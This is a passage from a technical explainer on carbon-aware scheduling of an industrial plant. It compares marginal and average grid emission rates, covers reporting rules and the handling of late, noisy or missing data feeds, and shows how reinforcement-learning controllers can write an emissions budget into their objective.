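Shi and Yan's model covers every hour of 2025 and includes about 700 fossil-fuelled generating units, with their measured emission rates and a record of the hours each one ran. They add a data-centre campus to the grid, dispatch the units in order of cost, and raise or lower the campus's demand by between 50 MW and 1 gigawatt (GW).

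At 9 a.m. on 20 January, the marginal unit in the model was a coal unit that emitted 0.96 tonnes per MWh and had 47.5 MW of spare capacity. A 100 MW increase in demand would use all of that capacity and take the rest from a gas unit emitting 0.40 tonnes per MWh. The increase would therefore cause about 0.66 tonnes per MWh, which the marginal rate of 0.96 overstated by 45%. For a 100 MW decrease in the same hour, the marginal rate was exact because the coal unit could reduce its output by the full amount.

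For a 50 MW increase, the marginal rate was off by more than 10% in 7% to 12% of hours, depending on the month, and for 100 MW the share was 15% to 21%. For 1 GW it was 60% to 83% in every month except July, when it was 42%. In July, gas turbines and gas steam units with emission rates between those of coal and efficient gas plants met more of the increase, so moving from one unit to the next changed the rate less.

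The errors go in both directions, so a scheduler can't remove them with a correction factor, but they largely cancel over time. The emissions rates for 100 MW increases and decreases differed by more than 10% in a quarter to over a third of hours, yet their monthly averages never differed by more than 0.025 tonnes per MWh. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, a study of the western US grid by Cote and Sun (2025), fits this pattern. They added a 200 MW load at a random place and hour 1,000 times, and according to Shi and Yan, the total increase in emissions was 114% of what marginal rates predicted. An error of that size may be tolerable when choosing a site for a data centre that will run for years, even if the marginal rate is often wrong for a particular hour.

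Shi and Yan also compare the emissions that a campus causes with those it would report at the grid's average rate. If it added 100 MW of demand in every hour of January, it would cause about 48,300 tonnes and report 25,800. The reported figure is lower because the average includes nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power, which don't respond to the extra demand. Over the year, between 47% and 59% of the emissions caused would appear in other consumers' reports, because the extra tonnes raise the average that everyone on the grid uses.

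The study's main weakness is that its model has no transmission network. In the model, any running unit can respond to demand anywhere, but on the real grid full power lines often prevent this. PJM publishes its own marginal emissions rate every five minutes, and in January and July between 21% and 29% of its values for a Virginia data-centre hub were negative or lay between typical gas and coal rates. The model produces no negative values and too few intermediate ones. It also has coal at the margin in 45% to 49% of hours, against 21% to 28% of PJM's intervals. Shi and Yan expect that adding a network would make the marginal rate wrong more often, but they haven't shown this. The excess of coal suggests that the model may overstate the emissions caused by new demand, and therefore the gap in reporting. The study also covers only one year, leaves out imports and exports, and sets daily gas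 prices so that coal output matches the record.

The factory in the running example draws a little over 1 MW on average, so the size of its load changes hardly matters. But if a thousand such factories had controllers following the same signal, their combined load would shift like that of a gigawatt campus.

### Shifting demand on the Texas grid

*Reducing electric grid emissions using flexible data centers* (Chen, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) reports less clear-cut results from a detailed network simulation, a close replica of the Texas electricity market with nearly 8,900 connection points. Most of the researchers work at Google, which has itself scheduled computing by average carbon intensity. They simulated a 400 MW data centre that ran at 480 MW in the nine best hours of each day, as ranked by a given signal, and at 320 MW in the nine worst, which kept its daily electricity use the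 same. They compared the whole grid's emissions in 2023 with those under constant data-centre demand, at one site in the windy north of the state and another in the east, where coal and gas dominate.

| Signal followed | CO2 saved, northern site (thousand tonnes a year) | CO2 saved, eastern site (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Local electricity price | 20.8 | 6.3 |
| Wind and solar output in the zone | 17.8 | −4.3 |
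| Average carbon intensity | 10.9 | −8.8 |
| WattTime's marginal estimate | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| A daily choice among signals | 42.9 | 18.9 |
| Best possible schedule | 65.4 | 36.4 |

At the eastern site, following the average signal raised the grid's emissions, as in the day-and-night example. The marginal estimate from WattTime, a nonprofit, did better there, but in the north it saved slightly less than the average did. Following the price worked better than following either signal at each site. Wind and solar farms often bid zero or less, so a very low price usually means that the grid has more renewable power than it can use, and extra demand then adds little or no CO2. Higher prices are a poor guide to whether coal or gas would meet the extra demand.

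No signal was best every day, so Chen and colleagues wrote a rule that chooses the next day's signal based on the season and the lowest local price. It saved two to three times as much emissions as using price alone. They tuned and tested the rule on the same year of simulated data, though they tested each day with a rule fitted to the other days. They did not simulate forecast errors. Even the best possible schedule would have saved only about 5.8% of the northern data centre's reported footprint and 3.2% of the eastern one's. Finding that schedule requires the grid operator's network model and the generators' confidential bids, which a data centre doesn't have.

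### The dispute over marginal rates

Most researchers on both sides accept that a change in demand affects only some power stations. They disagree about whether anyone can estimate the effect well enough to act on it. An operator can record which stations ran, but can't observe which ones would have run if demand had been slightly higher. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (Wiesner and Kao, 2025) concludes that the marginal rate is unsuitable for both reporting and scheduling. Providers estimate it with models trained on past prices and grid behaviour. These models can give widely different estimates, and no measurement can show which is right.

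Electricity Maps, a company that supplies carbon data, has stopped offering marginal emissions rates and recommends averages that account for power flows between regions. In *Marginal signals explained (Part 7)*, it cites the German grid operator 50Hertz, which chose average factors because identifying the marginal plant was "extremely complex or even impossible".

WattTime agrees that nobody can measure marginal emissions directly, but argues that the effect of demand on emissions can still be estimated (WattTime, 2022). Medical researchers likewise estimate a drug's effect even though no patient both takes it and goes without it. Support for marginal rates also comes from outside the organisations that supply them. Brander and Haxhimusa (2025), who estimated marginal factors for Europe's electricity markets, find them more accurate than average ones for judging changes in demand. Their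 statistical method allows for outages and for limits on how fast power stations can change their output.

The lack of a measurement seems a more serious problem for compliance than for scheduling. A scheduler that uses a mediocre estimate loses some of the possible savings, but a company that can choose among several unverifiable estimates when it reports against a legal limit can pick the one with the lowest total. An average rate at least comes from generation records that an auditor can check, though this check doesn't show that the company's decisions reduced emissions.

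Another objection is that marginal rates usually treat the existing power stations as fixed, although a factory that uses electricity for twenty years affects which stations companies build and close. Electricity Maps' *Marginal signals in practice* argues that optimising for short-run marginal emissions does not reduce a grid's emissions in the long term. Chen and colleagues cite modelling in which short-run marginal rates did worse over many years than either average rates or long-run marginal rates, which include the effect on construction. WattTime accepts that lasting changes in demand can have different effects from brief ones, but noted in 2022 that estimates of those effects were far more uncertain. Its *Average vs. Marginal Emissions* describes a scientific consensus for using marginal rates to judge load shifting, new sites and new renewables. That seems well founded for shifting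 demand by a few hours, but the choice between short-run and long-run rates matters a good deal for new sites and new renewables.

Wiesner and Kao propose that grid operators instead report excess power, meaning electricity that stations could supply but nobody is using. If the signal is 200 MW, a data centre can see how much load it can add before another station has to start, whereas a low marginal emissions rate doesn't give that limit. California's grid operator already publishes hourly figures for the power it curtails, and several other grids publish similar data.

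In their illustration, a grid has solar panels, flexible gas stations and coal stations that take hours to adjust. Between 3 a.m. and 8 a.m. the coal stations produce more than the grid needs. The estimated marginal rate is high because the marginal fuel is coal, even though using the surplus would add no emissions. This seems to be a fault in how providers estimate the rate rather than in the concept. Under the formula above, demand that uses only surplus power leaves E unchanged, so its marginal rate is zero.

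Excess power also provides no way to rank hours that have none. Chen and colleagues note earlier test-network studies in which following excess low-carbon capacity sometimes raised total emissions. Shi and Yan suggest another way to deal with quantity, in which a grid operator publishes directional intensities for standard sizes from 100 MW to 1 GW. This would require one extra run of the operator's dispatch model for each size and direction.

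### What companies have to report

Most companies report electricity emissions under the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a set of voluntary accounting standards that many disclosure laws now build on. The Protocol calls these emissions Scope 2 and requires two figures, neither of which uses marginal rates. The location-based figure uses the average emissions intensity of the grid where the company operates. The market-based figure depends on the electricity the company has contracted to buy, including through renewable energy certificates.

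The organisation is revising these rules. Its draft would have required large companies to match clean-power purchases to their consumption hour by hour, and to buy from sources that could plausibly deliver to their grid. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports nearly 1,100 responses and low support for both requirements. According to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*, 22% of respondents, and only 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Opponents feared it would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. In July 2026 the standards board asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches instead of one.

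The draft would also require companies to calculate the location-based figure with the most precise average factor that is free, public and credible, which in some places would be an hourly one. Some respondents wanted reports to reflect real benefits from moving demand to cleaner hours, while others doubted that such shifts reduce emissions much. The day-and-night example gives a reason for caution. With a single annual factor of 0.40, the plant's reported emissions stay the same when it moves its work. With hourly averages, they fall by 1,000 tonnes, even though the grid's emissions rise.

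Marginal methods may get their own statement in corporate emissions reporting. GHG Protocol (2026) describes a proposal for three separate statements, one for physical emissions, one for market instruments such as certificates, and one for the effects of a company's actions. The third would use consequential methods, which compare emissions with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The organisation is merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and plans to consult on a combined draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the standard in the fourth quarter of 2028. Until then, it advises companies adopting the three-part approach early not to subtract one statement's figures from another's.

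### Matching the signal to the decision

The average rate is better for counting emissions against a budget because consumers' shares add up to total emissions. In Case II of the three-generator grid, applying the marginal rate to every consumer would assign 48 tonnes when the generators emitted 20. In Case I, it would assign 9.6 tonnes when they emitted 37.6. Budgets that used marginal rates could therefore be far too strict or far too lax, however fairly the limit was divided.

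An operator deciding when to run a machine needs to know how much running it would change the grid's emissions. For a small load, the operator can use a marginal estimate, preferably checked against local prices or reports of excess power. A change of 300 MW or more needs an estimate specific to its size and direction, which grids don't yet publish. Decisions about where to build or whether to sign a twenty-year power contract need long-run estimates, and a planner should test whether the choice would stay the same under different assumptions about future power stations.

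The plant's controller has to do both jobs, so it needs two signals. The owner could use the grid's annual average to count emissions against the 3,000-tonne budget, and have the controller use a marginal estimate only to choose between hours. The controller could then meet the budget only by using less electricity, because moving work between hours would affect the grid without changing the count. This is stricter than necessary if some of the shifting reduces emissions. The owner could record those estimated savings separately, so that an error in the marginal rate would not put the plant over its budget or hide an overrun.

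## Working with late, noisy and missing data

The plant's controller depends on three live data feeds: its electricity meter, the average carbon rate and the marginal carbon rate. Feeds can be late, noisy, consistently too high or too low, or missing readings. Publishers also revise old figures, and some stop publishing. Fixing one problem can worsen another; for example, averaging readings reduces noise but adds delay.

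### Delay

Grid data arrive late because the publisher first has to gather output figures from many power stations. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, fetched data for nine Nordic electricity zones shortly after 7 a.m. on 2 November 2026. The last hour with complete figures for all nine was 5 a.m., so a live controller using that feed would have been working with data about two hours old.

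The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) writes a constant delay as o_t = s_{t−τ}, meaning that at time t the agent observes the state from τ steps earlier. Delays can also arise later, while the controller computes its choice or the machinery responds. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) states that only the total delay matters for the decision, so a furnace that takes an hour to heat up poses the same problem as a reading that is an hour old.

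Delay makes learning harder because the same observation can go with several different present states. Suppose the latest temperature reading from an oven is 20 minutes old and too low. The right action depends on whether the controller has already turned up the heat since then. If it can't tell, it may turn the heat up again and overshoot. The usual remedy is to add the actions taken since the last reading to the state:

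x_t = (s_{t−τ}, a_{t−τ}, …, a_{t−1})

With this longer state, the problem is a Markov decision process again and ordinary training methods apply, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with the delay. If the controller chooses among three settings every hour, a two-hour delay gives 9 possible action sequences, and a 24-hour delay gives 282 billion. A neural network can generalise across similar sequences, but it still needs more training data.

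When the delay varies, readings can arrive out of order. The *Conservative Agent* study assumes that the agent uses a reading only after it has used all the earlier ones. This keeps the record consistent, but if one message were lost, the agent could not use any later reading. A working controller therefore needs a deadline after which it treats a reading as missing.

Faster sensors can't remove the delay in a building's response to heating and cooling. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) explains that concrete walls and furniture store heat that no instrument measures, so the effect of an action may become clear only after several control intervals. The study's controller predicts this slow response with a learned model and uses the prediction as a baseline for comparing actions, so any error in the model carries over into the comparison.

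A record of past actions helps only with what those actions affect, such as the oven's temperature. The plant has almost no effect on which power station is marginal, so the controller has to forecast it, and that can be hard even five minutes ahead. Shi and Yan sorted PJM's five-minute marginal rates at Ashburn, a data-centre hub in Virginia, into four states: negative, typical of gas, typical of coal, and in between. Consecutive readings were in the same state 48.5% of the time in January 2025 and 46.0% in July. If the readings had been independent, those figures would have been 41.4% and 32.5%. The rank correlation between consecutive readings (0 if unrelated, 1 if always ranked in the same order) was 0.13 in January and 0.18 in July.

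A controller that starts a furnace because the latest reading looks clean is acting on very little information. An hour-long run spans twelve readings, so a forecast of their average would be more useful than the latest reading.

### Random error and constant bias

At its old pace the plant emits 4,000 tonnes a year, or about 0.46 tonnes an hour. Suppose each hourly reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20%, which is 0.091 tonnes. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, so the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of readings:

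error in the year's total = 0.091 × √8,760 ≈ 8.5 tonnes

A meter that always reads 3% low puts the total off by 120 tonnes, fourteen times the error from the noisy meter, although each of its readings looks far more accurate. For an annual budget, a cheap, very noisy meter may be better than a precise one with a small bias.

Noise matters more for a limit on a rate, because errors in separate readings don't cancel as they do in a total. Suppose the plant draws 1.6 megawatts through its 2-megawatt connection, and its power readings have the same 20% error, normally distributed. About one reading in ten will falsely show an overload. If the plant actually draws 2.2 megawatts, about a third of the readings will show no overload. Averaging 24 hourly readings cuts the error to about 4%, but the average lags the present by 11.5 hours. That delay is acceptable for counting carbon, but it makes the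 average useless for protecting a cable.

Noise also slows learning. If two schedules' emissions differ by 1%, the controller would need about 3,200 hourly readings of each, or more than four months per schedule, for that difference to equal two standard errors. This is one reason to train in simulation, where designers can compare schedules without noise.

Errors in a running total carry over from one reading to the next. In *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026), the simulated power meters have independent errors, but the energy figures are sums of the power readings, so their errors accumulate. The plant's count E behaves the same way. If it is 5 tonnes too high on Monday, it will be about 5 tonnes too high on Tuesday. If designers added a fresh random error to E at every training step, the controller would learn to act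 as if errors disappear by the next hour.

Bias can come from a badly calibrated meter, an outdated carbon figure or a method that leaves out some sources. If every reading is too low by the same percentage, the controller still ranks schedules correctly but overshoots the budget. Uneven bias can also make it rank schedules incorrectly. For example, if one furnace's meter reads 10% low, the controller may move work there, which reduces measured emissions but not real ones.

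Some biases are far larger than 3%. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that an industry consultant predicted a revised US method would raise some oil and gas companies' reported methane four to ten times, while another consultant expected an increase of roughly 16%. If the revised method is closer to the truth, averaging more of the old figures would not have revealed the bias.

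Published accuracy figures often don't show whether errors are bias or noise. *Carbon Emission Flow Tracing* (2025) compares modelled emissions for California's grid with the operator's own data and reports average errors between 2.6% in December and 13.4% in June. These averages don't indicate whether the estimates were too high or too low. Errors averaging 13% would barely affect an emissions budget if they cancelled out over a month, but would make it unreliable if they were always in the same direction.

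Without an independent check such as a second meter, the owner can only protect against bias by leaving a margin. If the meter may read up to 3% low, the controller has to stop at a recorded 2,910 tonnes to stay within a 3,000-tonne budget. Calibrating the meter probably costs less than giving up those 90 tonnes every year.

### How choosing the best forecast creates bias

Random forecast errors no longer average out when a controller uses the forecasts to choose an hour. Suppose all 24 hours of tomorrow are equally clean, and the forecast for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50 g/kWh. The controller picks the hour with the lowest forecast. The lowest of 24 such errors is on average 1.95 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen hour is on average about 97 g/kWh dirtier than forecast, even though no single forecast is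 biased. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The gap grows with the number of hours available, from about 71 g/kWh for 8 hours to about 125 g/kWh for 96.

Here the choice of hours doesn't change the plant's actual emissions, because every hour has the same true rate. But if the plant used 2,500 MWh in hours chosen this way and recorded them at their forecast rates, it would undercount its emissions by about 240 tonnes. It can correct this by treating the figure as provisional and recalculating it when the measured rates arrive.

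For planning, the controller can shrink each forecast towards the day's average. If true rates vary between hours with standard deviation τ and forecast errors have standard deviation σ, the best estimate keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of each forecast's difference from the average. If both are 50 g, that fraction is one half. The hour with the lowest forecast then appears to be 138 g below average but is really 69 g below, while perfect forecasts would identify an hour 97 g below. The controller therefore gets about 70% of the possible saving, but the unadjusted forecasts would predict twice the saving it gets. Errors shared by neighbouring hours reduce this effect because they shift the forecasts together without changing their ranking.

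An error of 50 g is realistic for some grids. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined several machine-learning models in *EnsembleCI* to forecast average carbon intensity on 11 grids up to four days ahead. They tested the US forecasts on the second half of 2022 and the European ones on the second half of 2021.

| Grid | Main sources | Mean error, day 1 | Mean error, day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso Electric (Texas and New Mexico) | Gas, solar | 1.1% | 1.2% |
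| PJM | Gas, nuclear, coal | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| Poland | Coal, wind, gas | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Sweden | Hydro, nuclear, wind | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Texas (ERCOT) | Gas, wind, coal | 7.7% | 11.2% |
| Spain | Wind, nuclear, solar | 11.4% | 25.6% |
| Germany | Wind, coal, solar | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Average of all 11 | | 5.9% | 9.6% |

Forecasts are worst where wind and sun supply much of the electricity, which is also where moving work between hours can save the most. Percentage errors can mislead because average carbon intensity differs between countries. At each country's 2024 average, the day-one error is under 2 g/kWh in Sweden, about 24 g/kWh in Poland and about 39 g/kWh in Germany. If Germany's errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is nearly 50 g/kWh.

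Newer general-purpose forecasting models may do better. Nicolaysen tested three models pretrained on many kinds of time series, without training them further on Nordic carbon data. Over 2025, their average errors in forecasting the next 96 hours were 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points lower than those of two conventional methods. However, the models' training data may have included the test period. On 14 days after all three models were released, the advantage was similar in size, but 14 days is far too few to confirm a difference that small.

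Forecast errors of this size only slightly reduce the emissions savings from scheduling. West and colleagues shifted scientific computing jobs in Great Britain according to average carbon intensity, then added errors to the forecasts. Perfect forecasts would have cut emissions by 34% with one day's flexibility and 43.5% with four days'. A 15% error reduced those savings by 2.0 and 4.3 percentage points, respectively. A rough forecast can be good enough for choosing hours even when it is too optimistic for emissions accounting. This may not hold for marginal carbon intensity, which they found much less regular. In northern Texas, average intensity followed a similar pattern on two days one week apart, while marginal intensity differed greatly.

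### Gaps and revised figures

PJM's marginal feed was missing 40 of its 288 five-minute values on 23 January 2025 and 16 the day before. The same intervals were missing for Ashburn, the surrounding zone and PJM as a whole, so switching to another location's rate would not have filled the gaps.

If software treats missing readings as zero, a week without readings would remove about 77 tonnes from the plant's count, and a learning agent would treat those hours as the cleanest of the year. Nicolaysen's study instead fills up to six hours of a gap by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side, then holds the value for the rest. That is convenient for studying past data, but a live controller doesn't yet have the reading after the gap. The study also scores forecasts against the filled series, so a forecast can get credit for matching a value that nobody measured.

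Designers can instead show the controller that data are missing by giving it the last reading, its age and a flag that marks it as old. During training, they delete readings at random so that the policy learns to act without them. Training this way takes longer and probably makes the policy more cautious. Random deletions may also be easier to handle than real outages, because a storm can strain the grid and cut the data link at the same time.

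Revisions are harder to notice because the feed appears to be working normally. Like a mid-year cut in the limit, they have the largest effect on what is left of the budget. If the publisher raises the year's average rate from 0.40 to 0.42 tonnes per MWh at the end of June, the plant's recorded total rises from 2,000 to 2,100 tonnes, leaving 900 tonnes. This 5% revision cuts the electricity the plant can still use by 14%, from 2,500 to 2,143 MWh. The owner could agree in advance to freeze old figures, which would protect production, but the extra emissions would still reach the atmosphere.

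A change in how emissions are calculated can also look like a change in behaviour. EQT, a large US gas producer, named the revised methane rule as one reason its reported emissions rose in 2025, according to Santarsiero. A system trained to lower the reported number would have received a lower reward for the same physical operation. If the company has kept the underlying data, it can remove the false jump by recalculating earlier years' emissions with the new method.

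Designers also need to know which version of a figure was available at the time. A controller trained on corrected data will rely too heavily on its inputs when it runs on first releases. The remedy is to archive every version with its date, starting early because old forecasts are often hard to recover. *Predictive Control of EV Overnight Charging with Multi-Session Flexibility* (2025) used a stored series of British carbon forecasts that covered only one step ahead. To test charging plans over several nights, the study reconstructed longer forecasts from the published error rates of CarbonCast, an earlier forecasting tool.

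### Sources that disappear

MethaneSAT, a satellite that measured methane from oil and gas fields, launched in March 2024, and operators lost contact with it on 20 June 2025. Its last contact with a ground station had shown nothing unusual, so a controller that waited for its data source to deteriorate before arranging a backup would have had no warning. According to MethaneSAT LLC, operators tried nearly 400 times over 21 days to restore communication. Images from orbit showed the spacecraft intact but facing the wrong way. Investigators traced the failure to either the flight computer or the power system but did not find the root cause. The Environmental Defense Fund, the group behind the mission, reported in *MethaneSAT Loses Contact with Satellite* that the satellite had lost power and was probably beyond recovery.

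Governments can also stop collecting data. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires about 8,200 large emitters to report their emissions each year. *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) describes the resulting national inventory as the world's most complete. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed permanently ending the reporting requirement for 46 source categories. Under the proposal, no industry would have to report its 2025 emissions, and most of the oil and gas sector would be exempt until reporting year 2034 (EPA, 2025).

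The agency did not complete the repeal before the 2025 reports were due. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline from 31 March to 30 October 2026 and left the rest of the proposal to be decided later. In August 2026 Santarsiero still described the overhaul as expected. Oil and gas companies had publicly asked the agency to keep the programme while privately lobbying to weaken its methane rules.

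Even on the original timetable, these annual reports were too slow to control a machine. With the October deadline, emissions from January 2025 could go unreported for 21 months. The reports are more useful for exposing bias in faster estimates. If they stopped, a controller would keep running, and its own data would not show that this check was missing.

The best protection is a second data source with different instruments and a different owner. The two sources should overlap for a while so that the plant's owner can measure the difference between them. Without the overlap, switching to a feed that reads 5% higher would look like a 5% rise in emissions. The plant's owner has to pay for both feeds during the overlap.

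### What to do when a feed stops

The controller first has to detect that its data is faulty. A missing message is easy to detect, but a frozen feed keeps sending a plausible number. Checking the time of each measurement catches some frozen feeds, as does an alarm for values that repeat exactly. The alarm needs a different setting for each grid because some grids normally vary more than others. PJM's marginal rate should rarely stay the same for an hour, but carbon intensity in one Norwegian zone varies so little that Nicolaysen's conventional baseline forecasts it with an error of 0.72%.

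Holding the last value works for quantities that change little during an outage, such as the temperature of a large water tank over ten minutes. It fails for PJM's marginal rate, which is more likely than not to change state at the next reading. For average carbon intensity, yesterday's value at the same hour is usually a better guess than the last one received, because the average tends to follow a daily pattern. When one of its conventional forecasts fails, the software in Nicolaysen's study makes a similar substitution and flags it.

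Worst-case assumptions work well for the carbon count. If the average rate is missing for a week, the plant can use 0.60 tonnes per MWh, the night-time rate in the earlier example, and record 115 tonnes instead of 77. It can then subtract the difference when the real figures arrive. If the electricity meter fails too, the plant can assume it drew the full 2 megawatts its connection can carry, about 75% above its average load. The overcount grows for as long as the data is missing, and worst-case assumptions can be dangerous if they make the controller switch off something essential, such as a hospital's heating. They also don't help the controller choose between hours, since every hour gets the same value.

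For a long outage, a simple controller that doesn't need the lost feed seems the safest choice. It could spread the remaining budget evenly over the rest of the year, assuming a pessimistic carbon rate. With 1,500 tonnes left at the end of June and an assumed rate of 0.45 tonnes per MWh, the plant could use 3,333 MWh, 11% less than at 0.40. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) describe a research factory that returns to rule-based control when a storage temperature leaves its permitted range. That trigger depends on a working thermometer, so the system should also switch when its data is too old.

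The owner could combine these rules by time, using yesterday's pattern for the first few hours and the simple controller after a day. The count would use the worst-case rate from the first missing reading. A system that learns while it runs should stop updating its policy during the outage, or it will learn from its own guesses. The learned policy also shouldn't take over again at the first new message, because a faulty link can drop in and out and switch the machines back and forth. It is safer to wait for several hours of good readings and recalculate the running total first.

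## Writing the limit into the objective

Once the plant's owner has an emissions budget and a way to count emissions against it, designers can write the budget into the controller's objective in five main ways. The loosest penalizes emissions but allows the controller to exceed the budget, and the strictest blocks any action predicted to exceed it.

In the table, r is the plant's profit in an hour, c is its emissions in that hour, E is its emissions so far this year, and T is its total emissions for the year. The charge λ is in euros per tonne.

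| Method | Formula | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Maximise the total of r − λc | None about T | The plant pays the charge and exceeds the budget. |
| Constrained Markov decision process with a multiplier | Maximise expected profit while the expected value of T is at most 3,000 | The budget holds on average | Many single years exceed it. |
| Chance or tail constraint | P(T > 3,000) ≤ 5%, or the average T in the worst 5% of years ≤ 3,000 | Breaches are rare, or the bad years are acceptable on average | The estimate of the bad years is wrong. |
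| Remaining budget as part of the state | Observe z = 3,000 − E, with a huge cost whenever z < 0 | The best policy never breaches, if any policy can avoid it | Training doesn't find the best policy. |
| Action filter | Allow an action only if the predicted emissions fit the budget | No breach while the predictions hold | No permitted action is left. |

### A fixed charge per tonne

Suppose the plant can run in three ways:

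| Schedule | Yearly profit | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Full production | €1,000,000 | 4,000 t |
| Reduced production | €700,000 | 3,000 t |
| Minimum production | €500,000 | 2,000 t |

Reduced production is the best schedule within the budget, but no fixed charge per tonne will make the controller choose it. Below €250, full production earns the most after the charge, and above €250, minimum production does. At exactly €250, full and minimum production both net zero, while reduced production nets −€50,000.

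*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows that the problem is general. A fixed penalty can reach only some of the possible trade-offs between two goals. It misses any option, such as reduced production, that does worse than a mixture of the options on either side.

Even where a suitable penalty exists, someone has to find it. In one example, the aim was to train a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a penalty that came close to this target took seven full training runs, while a method that used the target directly needed one.

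Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty hides changes to the requirement. If an engineer at the plant lowers the charge from €260 to €240, emissions double from 2,000 to 4,000 tonnes, but the change looks like routine tuning. Raising a written limit from 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes would be much harder to overlook.

They accept penalties for preferences that people are willing to trade off, and their criticism doesn't cover penalties that apply only to the excess. In the example, a charge of €310 on each tonne above 3,000, and nothing below, makes reduced production the best choice, but such a charge has to be high enough to work. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes bridge-maintenance planners that lose reward whenever they overspend. It warns that a badly tuned penalty still allows overspending,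 and that much of the training time goes to plans that break the budget.

### A charge that adjusts during training

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit as a separate condition: maximise the expected total of r, subject to an expected total of c no greater than d. Here d is 3,000 tonnes. The usual way to solve it is to let training set the charge, which then becomes a multiplier:

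1. Start with λ at zero and an untrained policy.
2. Run the policy in simulation and record its profits and emissions.
3. Adjust the policy to increase r − λc.
4. Estimate J, the policy's average yearly emissions.
5. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J − d)), where η is a small step size.
6. Repeat from step 2 until λ and the emissions settle.

If the policy emits 4,000 tonnes and η is 0.01, the charge rises by €10 a tonne. Once emissions fall below the budget of 3,000 tonnes, the charge falls. Training thus finds the charge that fits the budget the owner chose. At the optimum, the charge λ equals the extra profit that one more tonne of budget would bring, which economists call the shadow price.

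*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) tests the method on a simulated factory with a carbon budget. The factory can hold up to eight units of stock, and demand switches at random between low and high. Each day the controller makes between zero and three units, which sell for 10 each. Making a unit costs 2 and emits 3.0 tons of CO2 with dirty energy, or costs 5 and emits 0.5 tons with clean energy. The budget of 31.35 is 30% of what the most profitable policy would emit. The problem is small enough to solve exactly, so Rawat can compare the learned policies with the optimum.

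| Method | Return | Emissions | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without a constraint | 257.8 | 99.08 | none |
| Learning with a multiplier | 178.4 | 28.44 | 1.40 |
| Exact optimum | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |

The multiplier method achieved about 96% of the best possible return. Its emissions figure is an average over ten training runs, with a standard error of 3.60. That implies a standard deviation of about 11 between runs, so some of the ten policies probably exceeded the budget.

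The optimal multiplier follows from the prices. Clean energy costs 3 more per unit and avoids 2.5 tons, which works out to 1.20 per ton avoided. At a charge of 1.20 per ton, clean and dirty energy both cost 5.60 per unit. The learned multiplier of 1.40 makes clean energy look cheaper than dirty energy everywhere, which helps explain why the learned policies left some of the budget unused on average.

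The factory's best policy randomises between dirty and clean energy in one situation, with a probability that brings expected emissions to exactly the limit of 31.35. A fixed rule always makes the same choice in a given situation, and switching that choice changes total emissions abruptly, so the fixed rules near the optimum emit either less or more than 31.35. The gain from randomising can be large. In a smaller problem about replacing an engine on a limited budget, Rawat's best fixed rule returns 3.45 and the best randomised rule returns 4.67.

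The plant could do the same by tossing a coin each January between full and minimum production. It would average 3,000 tonnes and €750,000, more than the €700,000 from reduced production. But a charge of €250 makes the two schedules equally good, so the charge alone doesn't determine how often to use each. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the optimal policy. Its method gives the policy the multiplier (here, the charge) as an input and keeps updating the multiplier during operation. At the plant, a 4,000-tonne year would raise the charge above €250 and lead to a 2,000-tonne year.

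### Constraining power or a stand-in for it

A constraint works only as well as the quantity it limits. In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Tao and Liu (2026) trained three controllers for battery-powered underwater vehicles. The first received a reward only for its task, such as holding a position or following a path. The second also received a fixed bonus for small thruster commands, as a stand-in for saving energy. The third had a limit on average electrical power in watts, enforced with a multiplier.

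In simulations of three vehicles on four tasks each, the controller with the power limit used the least power in all twelve cases, 14% to 65% less than the task-only controller. The controller with a bonus for small commands used more power than the task-only controller in six of the twelve. Small commands don't always mean low power. In the simulator, power rises roughly as thrust^1.6 and is higher in reverse. If thrust is proportional to the command, four thrusters at half strength get the same bonus as one at full strength but draw about a third more power.

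With the power limit, one underwater vehicle that can also fly used 61% less power when hovering in water, but its success rate fell from 71% to 56%.

The bonus had both a poor proxy and a fixed weight, and the study changed both at once. Testing a fixed-weight penalty on watts would have shown how much each change mattered. Wang and colleagues also don't state the budgets they set, so readers can't check how closely the vehicles kept to them. The power figures come from a formula fitted to the thruster's datasheet, and the controllers have not yet run a real vehicle.

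### What an average permits

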